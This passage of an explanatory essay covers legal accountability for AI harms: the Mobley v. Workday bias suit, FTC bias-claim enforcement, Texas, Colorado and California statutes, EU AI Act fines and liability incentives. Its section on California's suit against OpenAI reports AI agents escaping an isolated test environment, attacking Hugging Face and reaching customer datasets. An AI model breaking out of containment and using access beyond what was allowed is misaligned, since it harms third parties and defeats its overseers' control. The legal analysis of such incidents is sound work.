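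In June the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order left private claims in place, so federal disparate impact cases now depend largely on applicants with the time and lawyers to bring them.

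### Claims of freedom from bias

IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this. The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that the images came from about 100,000 people. Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and it must have competent tests to support such claims.

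The FTC had to show that the advertising was misleading or lacked a reasonable basis. It did not have to prove that the software was unlawfully biased, or decide which definition of fairness a developer must meet. If the maker of the screening tool advertised it as "free of bias" because precision and false negative rates are the same for both groups, a customer could reasonably take the phrase to cover selection rates too, and those are 50% and 35%. The maker would be safer publishing all the figures.

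A company can defend itself against this kind of case by pointing to a procedure only if the procedure produced evidence for the claim. Consulting applicants, for example, would not support a claim about error rates. The main limitation of these cases is that a company can avoid them by claiming less. If the maker advertised only that its tool saves recruiters time, the tool's impact ratio could still be 0.70.

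### State laws on procedures

Texas offers a partial defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days after receiving notice to fix a violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each fixable violation the company leaves unfixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be fixed.

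The Texas act gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others. Adopting a framework therefore does not protect a company that fails to find the violation. The defence applies only under the Texas act, so it would not protect a company from Mobley's federal claims.

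The screening tool's maker might never need this defence, because unequal effects alone do not prove intent under the act. The intent requirement also makes the defence slightly odd, because a company that meant to discriminate would presumably know that without an internal review. The defence could still help a company that discovered intentional discrimination by one of its employees.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It presumed that they had done so if they followed the act's procedures, which for users included impact assessments, but the state could rebut that presumption. A company could use a separate defence only if it found and cured its violation and also followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

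Colorado postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the presumption that went with it. A company that sends every required notice can still be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

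California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains such a model must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the framework or making false statements about compliance. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still writes most of them and may find a weak framework easier to follow than a strict one.

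SB 53 does not make compliance with the framework a defence to other claims. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into a database without injuring anyone might fall outside that category.

California's 2025 employment regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, including the quality, scope, date and results of the tests and the employer's response to them. An employer that tested the screening tool, found a ratio of 0.70 and ignored the result could therefore weaken its defence.

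### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for about two and a half days. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated test environment. Hugging Face said they gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

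California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards for testing, missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

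OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition and on *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares. The alleged unfair acts include developing highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary posted on an online forum. The case includes no standard negligence claim, but the court may still have to judge whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

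In the American negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most tugs had none. The court treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not escape blame just by showing that its competitors had similar problems, though their practices could show which precautions were feasible.

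The other comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose better isolation would cost $2 million and lower the chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But for a new kind of AI agent, nobody has reliable values for P or L. A developer's internal warnings and near misses may therefore become the most important evidence of what it should have expected.

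Courts often treat a company's breach of its own policies, as alleged against OpenAI, as evidence of carelessness, because the company itself thought the precaution necessary. If courts treated a breach as conclusive, companies would have a reason to write vaguer policies. A court can avoid creating that incentive by also asking what a careful developer would have done without the policy.

California seeks court-ordered changes, repayment, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting each misleading statement separately could produce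 a much larger sum, but the court-ordered changes would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Other states have tried different legal routes. Florida's suit over harm to ChatGPT users claims both negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Negligence concerns a company's conduct, but strict liability for a defective product does not require proof of carelessness, so careful procedures could defeat the first claim without defeating the second. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

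### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets maximum fines by type of breach. For most companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Breaking most duties on high-risk systems or transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
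| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For small companies, the lower figure applies. If the screening tool's maker had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €600,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

On 2 August 2026, the EU began enforcing the AI Act rules that were already in effect. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). It also supervises compliance with the rules on prohibited practices and transparency for systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models and for systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office has opened channels for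 complaints and whistleblowers, but EUbusiness notes that enforcement also depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

Neither the Commission nor a national authority appears to have announced a fine under the Act by early December 2026. After only four months, the absence of fines is weak evidence about compliance. The high-risk rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so regulators cannot yet fine a provider for breaking them.

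Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can require the provider of a high-risk system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights to remove the risk or withdraw the system, even if the system complies with the Act. Careful work can reduce a fine, because authorities must consider a company's technical and organisational measures, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to limit the harm.

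### Contracts and certificates

A customer's contract can require more than the law does. For example, an employer's contract could require the screening tool to have an impact ratio of at least 0.80 in a quarterly test on an agreed sample, and let the employer cancel if the tool fails. To cancel, the employer would only have to prove that the ratio was below 0.80. If the contract required only "industry best practice" or a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the maker could comply even if the ratio were 0.70.

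Applicants usually cannot enforce a contract between a maker and an employer. They may benefit indirectly if the maker has agreed to cover the employer's losses from discrimination claims, because an unfair tool then costs the maker money.

Governments can set terms for AI suppliers because they are large customers. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, US federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impacts and monitor it. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Losing an agency's business could matter more to a supplier than a small fine. However, the memorandum lets agencies decide what error rates are acceptable.

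Certifiers have a weaker sanction. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw it or narrow its scope if the company does not fix the problem. A harmful product alone may not lead to suspension. The breast implant maker PIP, for example, had a certified quality system throughout its fraud. Losing a certificate harms a company most when its customers' contracts require one.

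Private groups can also sue under California's unfair competition law, but unlike the attorney general, they must have lost money or property. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and seeks court orders.

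### Do procedural defences encourage care?

The effect of a defence depends on what a company must do to qualify for it. Suppose repairing the screening tool costs €200,000 and reduces the expected cost of legal claims from €500,000 to €100,000. Completing a framework's paperwork costs another €50,000. The table shows the maker's lowest expected cost with and without the repair.

| Legal rule | Without the repair | With the repair |
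|---|---|---|
| No defence | €500,000 | €300,000 |
| Complete defence for following a framework | €50,000 | €250,000 |
| Defence only if the company also finds and fixes the problem | €500,000 | €250,000 |

Under a complete defence, a maker's cheapest option is to leave the tool alone. The narrower defence gives the maker a reason to repair the tool, and a stronger one than having no defence would. It can also encourage testing. Without the defence, a maker may avoid looking for problems because applicants could use the results against the maker in court.

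These incentives disappear if applicants rarely find out why a tool rejected them. If only one in five of the expected claims reached the maker, leaving the tool unrepaired would cost €100,000 under the rule that allows no defence, which is less than the cost of the repair. The maker would then save money by doing nothing under any of the three rules. Publishing selection and error rates could therefore help applicants more than refining the wording of a defence.

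Experience with employment law supports the worry that organizations will comply only on paper. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of policies and grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Judges could do the same with AI impact assessments, which are at least as hard for a non-specialist to evaluate.

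The AI cases do not yet show which effect is stronger. None of the five has produced a ruling on whether following a recognised framework excuses a harmful system. Settlements also reflect bargaining and the cost of a trial, and regulators tend to choose cases they expect to win. Rite Aid's alleged failures were so basic that the case offers little guidance on a company that tested its system properly and still harmed people. *Mobley* may clarify when a software maker is liable for unequal outcomes, and the OpenAI case may clarify what precautions a developer owes the public. Either case could settle before a court rules.
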